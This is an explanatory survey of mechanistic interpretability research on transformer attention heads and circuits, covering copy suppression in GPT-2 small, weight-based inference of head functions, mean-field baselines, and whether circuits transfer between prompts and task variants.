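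Adding a condition to the description of a component's role can make it correctly predict behavior on new text. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in GPT-2 small that had seemed redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it responds only to a match of at least two preceding tokens, whereas head 5.5 needs only one. If so, then on text the researchers had not yet tested, breaking the longer match but leaving the last token in place should stop head 5.1 but not head 5.5. When they did this in natural text, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. "Copies after a match of two or more tokens" is longer than "copies", but it explains why head 5.1 is active on some repeated text and not on other repeated text.

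What a component does can also depend on an earlier component. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. Early in training, the network used the label shown next to the matching example. Later it used the label it had memorised for that character, as long as that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The two strategies gave opposite answers when the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. During training, the second-layer heads moved their attention from one label to the other.

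These second-layer heads had reversed by the standard used for memory and context heads, but throughout training they copied whichever label they attended to. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed its behaviour. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The description "copy the label that the first layer points to" fits the second-layer heads in both periods without exception. This change happened over training, not between inputs, but the same kind of explanation could apply to two prompts that lead the first layer to do different things.

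The successor head is a harder case because Gould and colleagues decided which job it was doing partly by looking at the correct next token. Their categories therefore can't be used to predict which job the head will do. The job might simply depend on which kind of word the head attends to, since its one writing matrix could map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and the last word of an organisation's name to an acronym.

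Jobs that seem separate may also turn out to be the same job. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few heads that help with unrelated aspects of translation and in different language pairs, and suggests that these heads' outputs share a component. If someone identified that component, a single description could replace the list of jobs.

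Li and colleagues tested head 9.3 in Gemma on two datasets and found that it favours memory after one false sentence and the prompt after a passage. From these results, researchers cannot yet predict what the head would do after two false sentences, or after one false sentence followed by a paragraph about plant cells. They would need some predictions of this kind to begin sorting prompts by the mechanism the model uses. They could lengthen the passage one sentence at a time, with irrelevant text of equal length as a control, and record what the head attends to and writes at each step. If the reversal always came when the head's attention moved from the country's name to the false capital, for example, that would explain why the head behaves differently on the two datasets.

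## Components with one operation and many effects

A head whose effect changes sign may still perform the same operation every time, as in the earlier four-input example. The best-documented real case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues named it and one other head Negative Name Movers because they lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head on ordinary web text and found that one rule explains most of its behavior.

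### Copy suppression step by step

The rule is that the head lowers the logit of a word if the model already predicts that word and the word already occurs in the text. In "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", copying it from earlier in the sentence.
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
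3. The head writes the opposite of the direction for "love" into the stream, which lowers that word's logit.

The right word is "war", so the head helps. It also helps in a sentence about users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", where the model was likely to repeat "Adobe" instead of continuing with "passwords". In the indirect object task, earlier layers copy the right answer, "Mary", and the head still suppresses it. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adds that this suppression isn't strong enough to change the model's prediction.

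Suppose the model gives a repeated word a probability of 0.6 and another word 0.2, and the head lowers the repeated word's logit by 1. The probabilities become 0.36 and 0.32. If the other word comes next, the head has raised the log probability of the correct word by 0.48. If the repeated word comes next, the head has lowered it by 0.52. The head performs the same operation in both cases, and whether that improves the prediction depends on which word comes next in the text.

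In this example, the head helps on average if the repeated word is right less than 48% of the time, which would mean the model's 60% was overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that the head improves the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. The sign of the head's average effect therefore depends on the dataset, and is negative on the indirect object task, where the copied name is always right, and positive on web text, where copying is often wrong.

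The same rule explains part of the self-repair in this task. Ablating the three Name Mover Heads weakened the prediction of "Mary", so the two negative heads suppressed it less. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

### How much of the head the rule explains

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of positions in web text where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its reduction in loss. In 80% of the cases they sampled, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's top ten predictions, the two words the head attended to most, and the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

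The researchers then examined the weights. If the head attends only to a given word, its writing matrix determines which logits fall. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the word's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The matrices that set the attention pattern gave a similar result. When they used the direction for predicting a word as the input at the current position, that same word was the best match in the whole vocabulary in 95.7% of cases.

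The third test removed everything from the head except the rule. From each word the head attended to, the researchers kept only the part of the output that lowered that word's own logit. They also kept this output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the result with mean ablation of the whole head:

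$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{rule}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the intact model's. The share is 1 if the reduced head does everything the full head does, and 0 if it does no better than the head's average output. It was 76.9% on web text. In the 1% of positions where ablating the head mattered most, it was 88.1%, so it must be lower than 76.9% over the rest.

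This is strong evidence for what the head does to a word once it attends to it, but the evidence about when it attends is weaker. The reduced head kept the original attention weights for the words that passed the filter, so the test didn't check whether the rule predicts how strongly the head suppresses them. The filter is also loose. It lets through ten tokens in a text of 200, and on its own it preserved 95.2% of the head's effect. A stricter version, in which the head could search only for directions that represent predicted words, preserved less. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when or how much the head suppresses copying.

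The remaining 23% could be a second job, many small exceptions, or a part of the same job that the rule describes too crudely. For example, the test discards any effect on related words, so a head that made "loves" less likely along with "love" would score lower even though it was still doing the same job.

### Reading an operation from the weights

McDougall and colleagues already had reasons to examine head 10.7. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of analysis to every head in six language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their method doesn't require running any text through the model. For each head, they compute

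$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ contains the input vector of each token, $W_{VO}$ is the head's writing matrix, and $U$ converts the result to logits. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends only to token $s$. (In most of the models, they also pass the input vectors through the first MLP layer, since later heads never see the raw vectors.)

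Elhelo and Geva then test the matrix against lists of word pairs. For the relation "country to capital", a head's score is the share of countries whose capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row. The best head in GPT-2 xl scored 0.98, or 42 of the 43 countries on the list. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. Some heads might pass for one of the 20 relations by luck, so Elhelo and Geva repeat the analysis with random matrices of the same size and spread. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 trained heads passed for at least one relation, as did five random matrices. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

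To test whether these scores reflect what heads do when the model runs, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded how often each head's output at the last word promoted the right partner. They did this once with each head forced to attend only to that word, and once with its usual attention. The correlations below are between the score from the weights and the score from the prompts, across the heads of GPT-2 xl.

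| Relation | Highest score from weights | Correlation, attending only to the word | Correlation, usual attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Word to last letter | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.88 means that heads with high scores based on their weights also tend to promote capitals when the model runs, not that any head does so on 88% of inputs. The correlation for heads attending only to the word is close to a consistency check, because a head that attends to a single word computes almost exactly what $M$ describes. The main difference is that earlier layers have already changed the word's vector. The figures for last letters are weak evidence either way, because every head in the model implements that relation very weakly or not at all.

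Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch their operation depending on the context, which would explain why the correlations fall with the usual attention. But a head's writing matrix is fixed, so only what the head reads can change, either because it attends to other words or because earlier layers have mixed other words into the vector. The drop from 0.97 to 0.70 for name copying therefore shows how much the method misses by analysing only the writing half of the head. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, the correlation for capitals was 0.85 both times.

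Ablation gave mixed results. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the 75 heads with the highest scores for capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while zeroing random heads lowered it only to 95%. Accuracy on comparison tasks stayed at about 90%. But in Llama-3.1 70B, zeroing 133 heads for "country to language" lowered accuracy only from 96% to 90%, and zeroing 154 heads for "noun to pronoun" didn't lower it at all. A head can therefore have an operation in its weights that makes little difference to the output, perhaps because the head attends elsewhere or other heads perform the same operation. Judging by their weights, 21 heads in GPT-2 small copy names, besides the three Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had identified only six of the 21 as backups.

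### When a fixed rule is too long

$M$ is a fixed rule for what the head writes, but in GPT-2 xl it has about 2.5 billion entries per head, too many for anyone to learn from by reading them. The explanation comes from short names for patterns in those entries, such as "country to capital". Elhelo and Geva had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for such patterns in the strongest entries of all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads, and its judgments of whether there was a pattern matched human judgments in 80% of the cases compared. The other heads may have operations that don't show up as pairs of single tokens, such as those involving position or idioms.

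Of the attention heads that passed the test for at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B covered relations from two or more of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Each of these heads can be described as having several roles or as performing a single operation, since one matrix implements all of its relations.

A component's name can also describe its weights only roughly. Gould and colleagues found that the weights of successor heads, which are named for promoting the next item in a series, also favour later items over earlier ones. Given "fifth", such a head promotes "eighth" more than "second". They also found features shared by numbers with the same last digit. Swapping these features often made the head treat one number as another. The method also worked for months, but it failed for days and letters. The rule "adds one to the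 last digit" is therefore more detailed than "promotes the next item", but it applies to fewer inputs.

### What a head writes on average

The writing matrix does not determine where a head attends. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how well a fixed rule could also describe that. Their rule uses only which tokens are present, not their order.

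Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention that a head pays to token $t$ from token $s$, over all texts that contain both. For a particular text $X$, they rescale these averages to sum to 1 and use them to predict the head's output:

$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_{st}\, \mu_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of what the head writes when it reads token $t$. (This form assumes that no token occurs twice.) If a text has three tokens with average attentions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the predicted weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, whatever order they come in. Adler and colleagues call $\hat{z}$ the mean field and treat the rest of the output as specific to the context:

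$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X} (A_{st} - \hat{A}_{st})\, v_t + \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_{st}\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

The first sum is large when the head's actual attention $A_{st}$ is unusual for these tokens. The second is large when what it reads from them, $v_t$, is unusual because earlier layers have added information from the context.

They used this to follow three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. At 19 points, they replaced the output of every head with its mean field and measured the change in loss. They did this only where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which cover 65% of text. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), even though the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. The effect of the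 replacement began to grow around step 128 and grew sharply from step 1,000 to step 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. Since the effect began to grow before then, fully formed induction heads can't be its only cause.

The heads fitted a fixed rule early in training because they had not yet learned to be selective. They hardly had roles at that stage, so the early result is not evidence that heads begin with fixed, context-free roles. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by only about a factor of 1.5 between tokens, as one would expect from random weights, compared with more than 20 at the end. The attention patterns barely changed before step 128, and the improvement during that period came from other parts of the network.

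The rule isn't enough in trained models. On ordinary text, replacing every head in GPT-2 small raised the loss by an average of 2.36 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about ten. On few-shot prompts, which give several examples of a task before the question, the loss rose by 9.90 nats in GPT-2 small and 18.02 in Gemma-2-2B.

For 1,000 tokens, the mean field is also longer than the head it explains, since $W$ has a million entries per head, about five times the number of weights in a GPT-2 small head. The mean field is more useful as a baseline, because it shows which part of a head's output one could have predicted from the text's vocabulary alone.

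### Regular heads are not always context-free

Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their output departs from this baseline. The 20 least regular heads include three induction heads, three Name Mover Heads and two Backup Name Mover Heads. Yet an induction head follows one of the shortest rules known for any head: "attend to what followed the last occurrence of this word, and copy it". Its output is hard to predict from the vocabulary because the rule depends on word order. Irregular output is therefore not evidence that a head lacks a fixed operation.

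A regular output isn't good evidence that a head ignores context. Several of the most regular heads always attend to the previous token. Suppose that "it" and "she" both occur in every text, and that "was" follows "it" in half of the texts and "she" in the other half. At "was", a previous-token head puts all of its attention on whichever of the two words came just before. Its average attention to each word is 0.5, so the mean field predicts 0.5 for each in every text and is always wrong. But the ranking averages the head's output over texts before comparing it with the prediction, so the errors cancel and the head looks perfectly regular.

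Adler and colleagues suggest that looking something up in the text takes both previous-token heads and induction heads, because induction heads rely on information that previous-token heads add at every position. On this view, a head can be reliable because it applies the same rule everywhere, even though the information it passes on depends entirely on the text.

Their experiments with few-shot prompts show that a large departure from the baseline is also a poor guide to which heads matter. They used two methods to look for the ten heads in Gemma-2-2B that carry the most information about a task, such as naming a country's capital. One method chose the heads whose average output on the task's prompts departed most from the mean field. The other, an existing method based on patching, chose heads whose output from intact prompts restored the right answer when patched into prompts with scrambled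 examples. The two selections shared only two or three heads. They then added up the selected heads' outputs and inserted the sum into prompts without examples.

| Task | Correct with heads chosen by patching | Correct with heads chosen by departure |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 91% | 1% |
| Word to antonym | 57% | 79% |
| English to French | 0% | 38% |

For capitals, most of the heads that carried the task were not among the ten that departed most from their usual output, even on prompts for that task. A small departure can matter more than a large one if later layers are more sensitive to it. The results for antonyms and French point the other way, so neither method of selecting heads can replace the other. To call a head context-free, one would need to compare its output with the baseline on each text separately, rather than rely on a low score averaged over web pages, and to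 state which kinds of text the claim covers.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Researchers tested most of the rules described so far on the same kind of data that the rules came from. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether patterns in familiar data predict a model's behavior on a different kind of data. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either correctly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())". A model could get every answer right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The unseen strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each bracket but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave different answers.

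Some models had a head whose attention on familiar strings separated violations (positions with more closing than opening brackets so far) from all other positions. These models usually applied the nesting rule to the unseen strings. A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb similarly predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow.

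The presence of these heads predicts which rule a model applies, but it doesn't show that the heads carry out that rule. Forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly made models with heads that always attended to violations worse at applying the nesting rule to unseen strings. But it made models with sign-matching heads better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule that their presence predicted. In the question experiment, removing the pattern made essentially no difference.

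The effects of ablation on familiar strings also didn't predict its effects on unseen strings well. Even ablating attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between a model's accuracy changes on the two kinds of string was 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings started at 99% or more and hardly changed, which left little variation to correlate.

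The sign-matching heads are a direct test of whether an operation holds on new inputs. On familiar strings, such a head attends to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. None of the unseen strings ends in a violation, so under this rule the heads should attend to the other positions. A quarter of them consistently attended to the violations instead. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to describe any internal mechanism in a way that applies to new kinds of data.

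Another possible explanation is that the heads differ from one another on the unseen strings without any of them having changed its operation. Every familiar string that contains a violation has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the unseen strings all have equal numbers. A head could follow the rule "attend to positions where the imbalance has the same sign as at the end" throughout, but this rule doesn't determine what happens when the imbalance at the end is zero. The familiar data contained no such case, so testing on it couldn't have shown what a head would do.

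## Whether a task has one mechanism

Researchers usually state a head's role relative to a task. For example, Wang and colleagues labeled heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small as name movers for the indirect object task, based on averages over sentences from 15 templates. An average can't establish the membership claim, that the model uses these heads on every such sentence, although the label is easy to read that way. Several studies from 2026 instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt, or for each version of a task, and compare the results.

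### Tracing one circuit per prompt

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use a tracing method that needs only one run of the model per prompt and no counterfactual input. They work backwards from the answer and look for why each attention head along the way attended where it did.

Leaving out scaling and bias terms, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

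$$\text{score}(d, s) = x_d^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that determine the head's attention pattern. The sum on the right breaks their product into pairs of matching directions, 64 per head in GPT-2 small. The $k$-th term is large when position $d$ carries the direction $u_k$ and position $s$ carries its partner $v_k$. Because the residual stream is itself a sum, each term divides further into the contributions of earlier components. A signal, in this method, is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

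The trace then goes as follows:

1. Find the components that contribute directly to the logit of the correct name.
2. For each attention head among them, score every incoming signal by how much it adds to the head's attention weight on the token in question, allowing for competition from other tokens.
3. Remove signals, starting with the highest score, until that weight falls below 2.5 times an even share of the attention.
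4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat from step 2 for the heads that wrote them.

With 20 positions to attend to, the threshold in step 3 is 0.125. A head whose weight is 0.13 on one prompt and 0.12 on another will have incoming edges in one circuit and none in the other, although its behaviour has hardly changed. The effect of each removal is also calculated only on one head's attention, which leaves out any change in later layers. In separate tests on the running model, however, removing the traced signals changed performance on the indirect object task much more than removing random signals did.

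### Families of circuits in three models

Franco and colleagues wrote 15 templates for the indirect object task, such as "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". Each template had two versions, one naming the indirect object first and one naming the subject first. They sampled 100 prompts from each version, 3,000 in total. For each prompt that a model answered correctly, they traced a circuit and treated it as a set of signals. They then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap between two sets).

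The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split into two families by name order. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped mainly by template, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma 2 2B, they had only a weak tendency to separate by either.

Circuits in the same family are less alike than the word "family" suggests. The table shows the average distance between two circuits from the same family, divided by the average distance between any two circuits for that model. A value of 1 means that circuits in the family are no more alike than circuits picked at random.

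| Model | Same name order | Same template (mean of 15) | Same template (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98–0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |

About half of all pairs of GPT-2 circuits have the same name order. If those pairs average 0.97, the other half must average about 1.03, so circuits with different name orders are only about 6% further apart than circuits with the same one. Name order gives the most visible split in this model, but sharing a template brings circuits together by about as much.

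The ratios could also understate the difference, because a Jaccard distance can't exceed 1. If the average distance were 0.9, two circuits from the same family would have an overlap of about 0.13, nearly twice the overlap of about 0.07 between two circuits from different families.

### A representative circuit for each family

To describe a family, Franco and colleagues pick the member that is closest on average to all the others:

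$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c \in F} \sum_{c' \in F} d(c', c)$$

Here $F$ is the set of circuits in the family and $d$ is the Jaccard distance. The result, which they call the representative circuit, is a circuit that the model used on one real prompt, so unlike an average over the family, it cannot combine edges that never occur together. But in a loose family, even the most central circuit may have little in common with a typical member, which is a particular concern with Gemma.

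The two representatives for GPT-2 small both contain name mover head 9.9, but the signals it receives in each differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals from examples of text where they were strong. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the second-item signal would pick out the wrong name, and the model instead relies on more general signals for repeated or parallel structure.

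Head 9.9 is therefore part of the mechanism in both representative examples. In both, it copies the name it attends to, but it finds that name differently in each. Other parts of the circuit change less. Head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals in both examples, and head 3.2 in one receives much the same signals as head 4.7 in the other, so those two heads may do the same job.

This account is tentative for two reasons. The descriptions are approximate, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test of whether the description fitted text with a strong signal better than random text. The two representative sentences also come from different templates, so some of the contrast may be due to wording rather than name order. Moving the second-item signal from "Kelly" to "Jack" while the model runs would test the account directly. If the account is right, head 9.9 should then attend to "Jack", and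 the same edit should have much less effect in sentences that name the indirect object first.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are". They took 1,000 prompts from 30 templates and scored every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt with a refined form of attribution patching. For each prompt, they kept the same number of top-scoring edges, enough for the circuits to match the model fairly well on average. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups.

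This may be partly because the templates differ in more than wording. In "The teachers the parent", the last word determines the verb, so the noun's number is available at the position where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention has to carry that information forward from earlier words. The counterfactuals also change different positions, the last word in the first template and words near the start in the second. A method that traces the difference between two inputs should therefore find different edges for the two templates, even in a well-organised model.

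The same two sentences give an example of a circuit that fails to transfer. Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 712 edges for the first sentence and one of 754 edges for the second, with about 164 edges in common. They then ran each sentence with only one circuit responding to the original input and all other edges held at their values from the counterfactual. The table shows the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

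| What responds to the original sentence | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The sentence's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other sentence's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the last figure, −0.22, as an intervention that backfired because the borrowed circuit made the model favour the wrong form. (They say the aim was to encourage plural verbs, although the sentence they print calls for a singular one.) A simpler reading is that the circuit did very little. The counterfactual, "The teachers the parents", calls for a plural verb, so the measure would be negative even with no circuit. The comparison leaves out that starting value, so the −0.22 could mean that the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction or that it didn't push it at all.

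Under either interpretation, the borrowed circuit is poorly suited to controlling the model. But transfer in the other direction worked fairly well, even though the two circuits share few edges. Low overlap therefore doesn't reliably predict whether one circuit can stand in for another.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A single circuit for a whole task can fit the model well even if prompts within the task rely on different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao show this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal parts, searched for one circuit, and tested it on each task separately.

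One pair of tasks combines addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, which requires identifying which object is in which box. Every circuit contained the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the circuits' faithfulness, where 1 means a circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
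| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for single tasks are useless on each other's task, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well as both of them because the search put two circuits together. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

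An edge that matters for only one task can still rank high when scores are averaged over a mixture of tasks. Suppose that one edge scores 0.8 on addition prompts and 0 on the others, while an unimportant edge scores 0.05 on both. In an equal mixture, the first edge averages 0.4, far above the second. A circuit limited to 5% of the edges has plenty of room for the important edges of both tasks. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, whereas one of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the indirect object task had 20.

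The merging can occur without an even split of prompts. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of indirect object sentences and repeated sequences gave a circuit that recovered 88% of the usual faithfulness on the indirect object task when only 30% of the prompts came from that task. Exact ablation of each edge gave a similar result for this pair, so gradient approximations alone don't explain the merging. But merging failed for addition and entity binding under a cruder scoring method, where the mixed circuit reached 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

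High faithfulness therefore shows that a circuit contains enough of what the model needs, but not that the model uses the whole circuit on any one prompt. A head in the mixed circuit could be essential for addition and irrelevant to boxes. Similarly, a head in a published circuit for a single task could be essential for some prompts and irrelevant to others.

### Moving circuits between versions of a task

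To find out whether this happens within real tasks, Rai, Geva and Yao made 32 variants of four tasks. In the indirect object task, for example, they changed the name order, added a third person, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant that differed in one respect.

Write $f(C_i, D_j)$ for the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts. A transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if

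$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

that is, if the borrowed circuit falls short of the variant's own by more than a noise allowance. They set the allowance $\epsilon$ by repeatedly resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
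| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding makes up three quarters of the pairs, so it dominates the totals. Results also differ a great deal between tasks. All nine pairs for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred in both directions, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit.

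The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three of them, one in each of three models, compare names with letters in the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Some of the other failures are slight. In one of the entity binding pairs, the circuit from one version of the task scored 0.92 on the other version, whose own circuit scored 0.98.

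One-way transfers, where one variant's circuit works on another variant but the other variant's circuit doesn't work on the first, are harder to interpret. Rai, Geva and Yao suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. The cause may also lie in the search rather than the model, if the search found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences with the subject first did better than the variant's own circuit on four of the six other variants, so the searches on those four had evidently missed useful edges.

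Testing circuits across name orders bears on the two families that Franco and colleagues found. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from sentences with the subject first scored 0.55 on sentences with the indirect object first, close to the 0.59 that those sentences' own circuit scored. The circuit from sentences with the indirect object first scored 0.52 on sentences with the subject first, compared with 0.85 for their own circuit. If each name order needed a separate mechanism, neither circuit should have worked well on the other's sentences. But a 5% budget could easily hold both mechanisms, just as it could hold circuits for two tasks.

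The criterion is also too strict about small shortfalls and too lenient about overshooting. Its noise allowance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The allowance can also be very small, so two of the five addition pairs count as one-way even though no borrowed circuit there fell short by more than about 0.03. A circuit that overshoots, however, always passes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the eighth box in a list scored 1.22 on questions about the first, which counts as a successful transfer.

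The overlaps between circuits need a similar correction, because circuits from two separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. The median overlap between variants was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Most pairs of variants therefore had circuits almost as similar as the method could be expected to show for a single mechanism.

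### Grouping prompts by the edges they use

Comparing variants works only if researchers guess the right variants. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore also tried to find the groups from the model's own computation, before averaging anything:

1. Give each prompt a list of attribution scores, one for every edge in the model.
2. Reduce the list to yes or no for each edge, keeping the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
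3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each cluster.

When the prompts came from different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method produced four clusters of indirect object sentences and three of repeated sequences. The circuits for repeated sequences were highly faithful on those sequences but close to useless on almost all of the indirect object sentences, and the reverse was also true. Circuits found from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks.

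Within a task, the clusters also largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs with no transfer. All of the indirect object prompts in these pairs, and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts, were in clusters dominated by one variant. However, the circuits from the clusters divided the prompts clearly in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups gave a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently more informative than random grouping.

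The method can't yet determine how many mechanisms a task has. Within tasks, Rai, Geva and Yao set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule split the prompts too finely. Clusters can also form around differences that don't matter. For example, moving a comma may slightly change the scores of thousands of edges while the model still computes the answer in the same way. A cluster is therefore evidence of a separate mechanism only if its circuit fails on the other prompts, which is why step 4 is important and why Rai, Geva and Yao treat the clusters as hypotheses.

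### Heads shared by instructions and examples

Some components seem to serve a task across very different prompts. One can ask a model for a capital with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose output, translated into words, names the task instead of the answer. They call these lexical task heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 writes something close to "cities" for both prompts.

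Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared by the two styles. The counting rule is generous, since a head qualifies for a style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, one of the ten words it promotes most is on a list of words describing the task. A head that does this on 15% of instructions and 15% of example prompts counts as shared, but if its activity on different prompts is unrelated, a randomly chosen instruction and example prompt would both engage it only about 2% of the time. The researchers also used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

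The patching experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, either instructions or examples, and inserted a scaled copy of the average into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify the task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts with either style. It didn't rise in the same way when the averages came from a related task, such as naming the country's currency. The heads therefore carry much the same information in both styles.

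This mechanism explains only part of the performance on most tasks, since the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of it depending on the task. Yang and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Davidson and colleagues (2025), who studied function vectors, another kind of internal signal that triggers a task. Mostly different heads produced these vectors for instructions and for examples. A model can thus share one part of a mechanism between two styles of prompt while using separate components for another part.

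Much of the variation in the shared heads was in their strength. When the model answered wrongly, fewer lexical task heads tended to be active and their outputs tended to be weaker. Strengthening the heads corrected some of the failures. The set of heads involved was fairly stable across styles, but the size of their contribution varied. A search that keeps only components above a cutoff would therefore make some of these changes in size look like changes in which heads are involved.

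### Why the studies disagree

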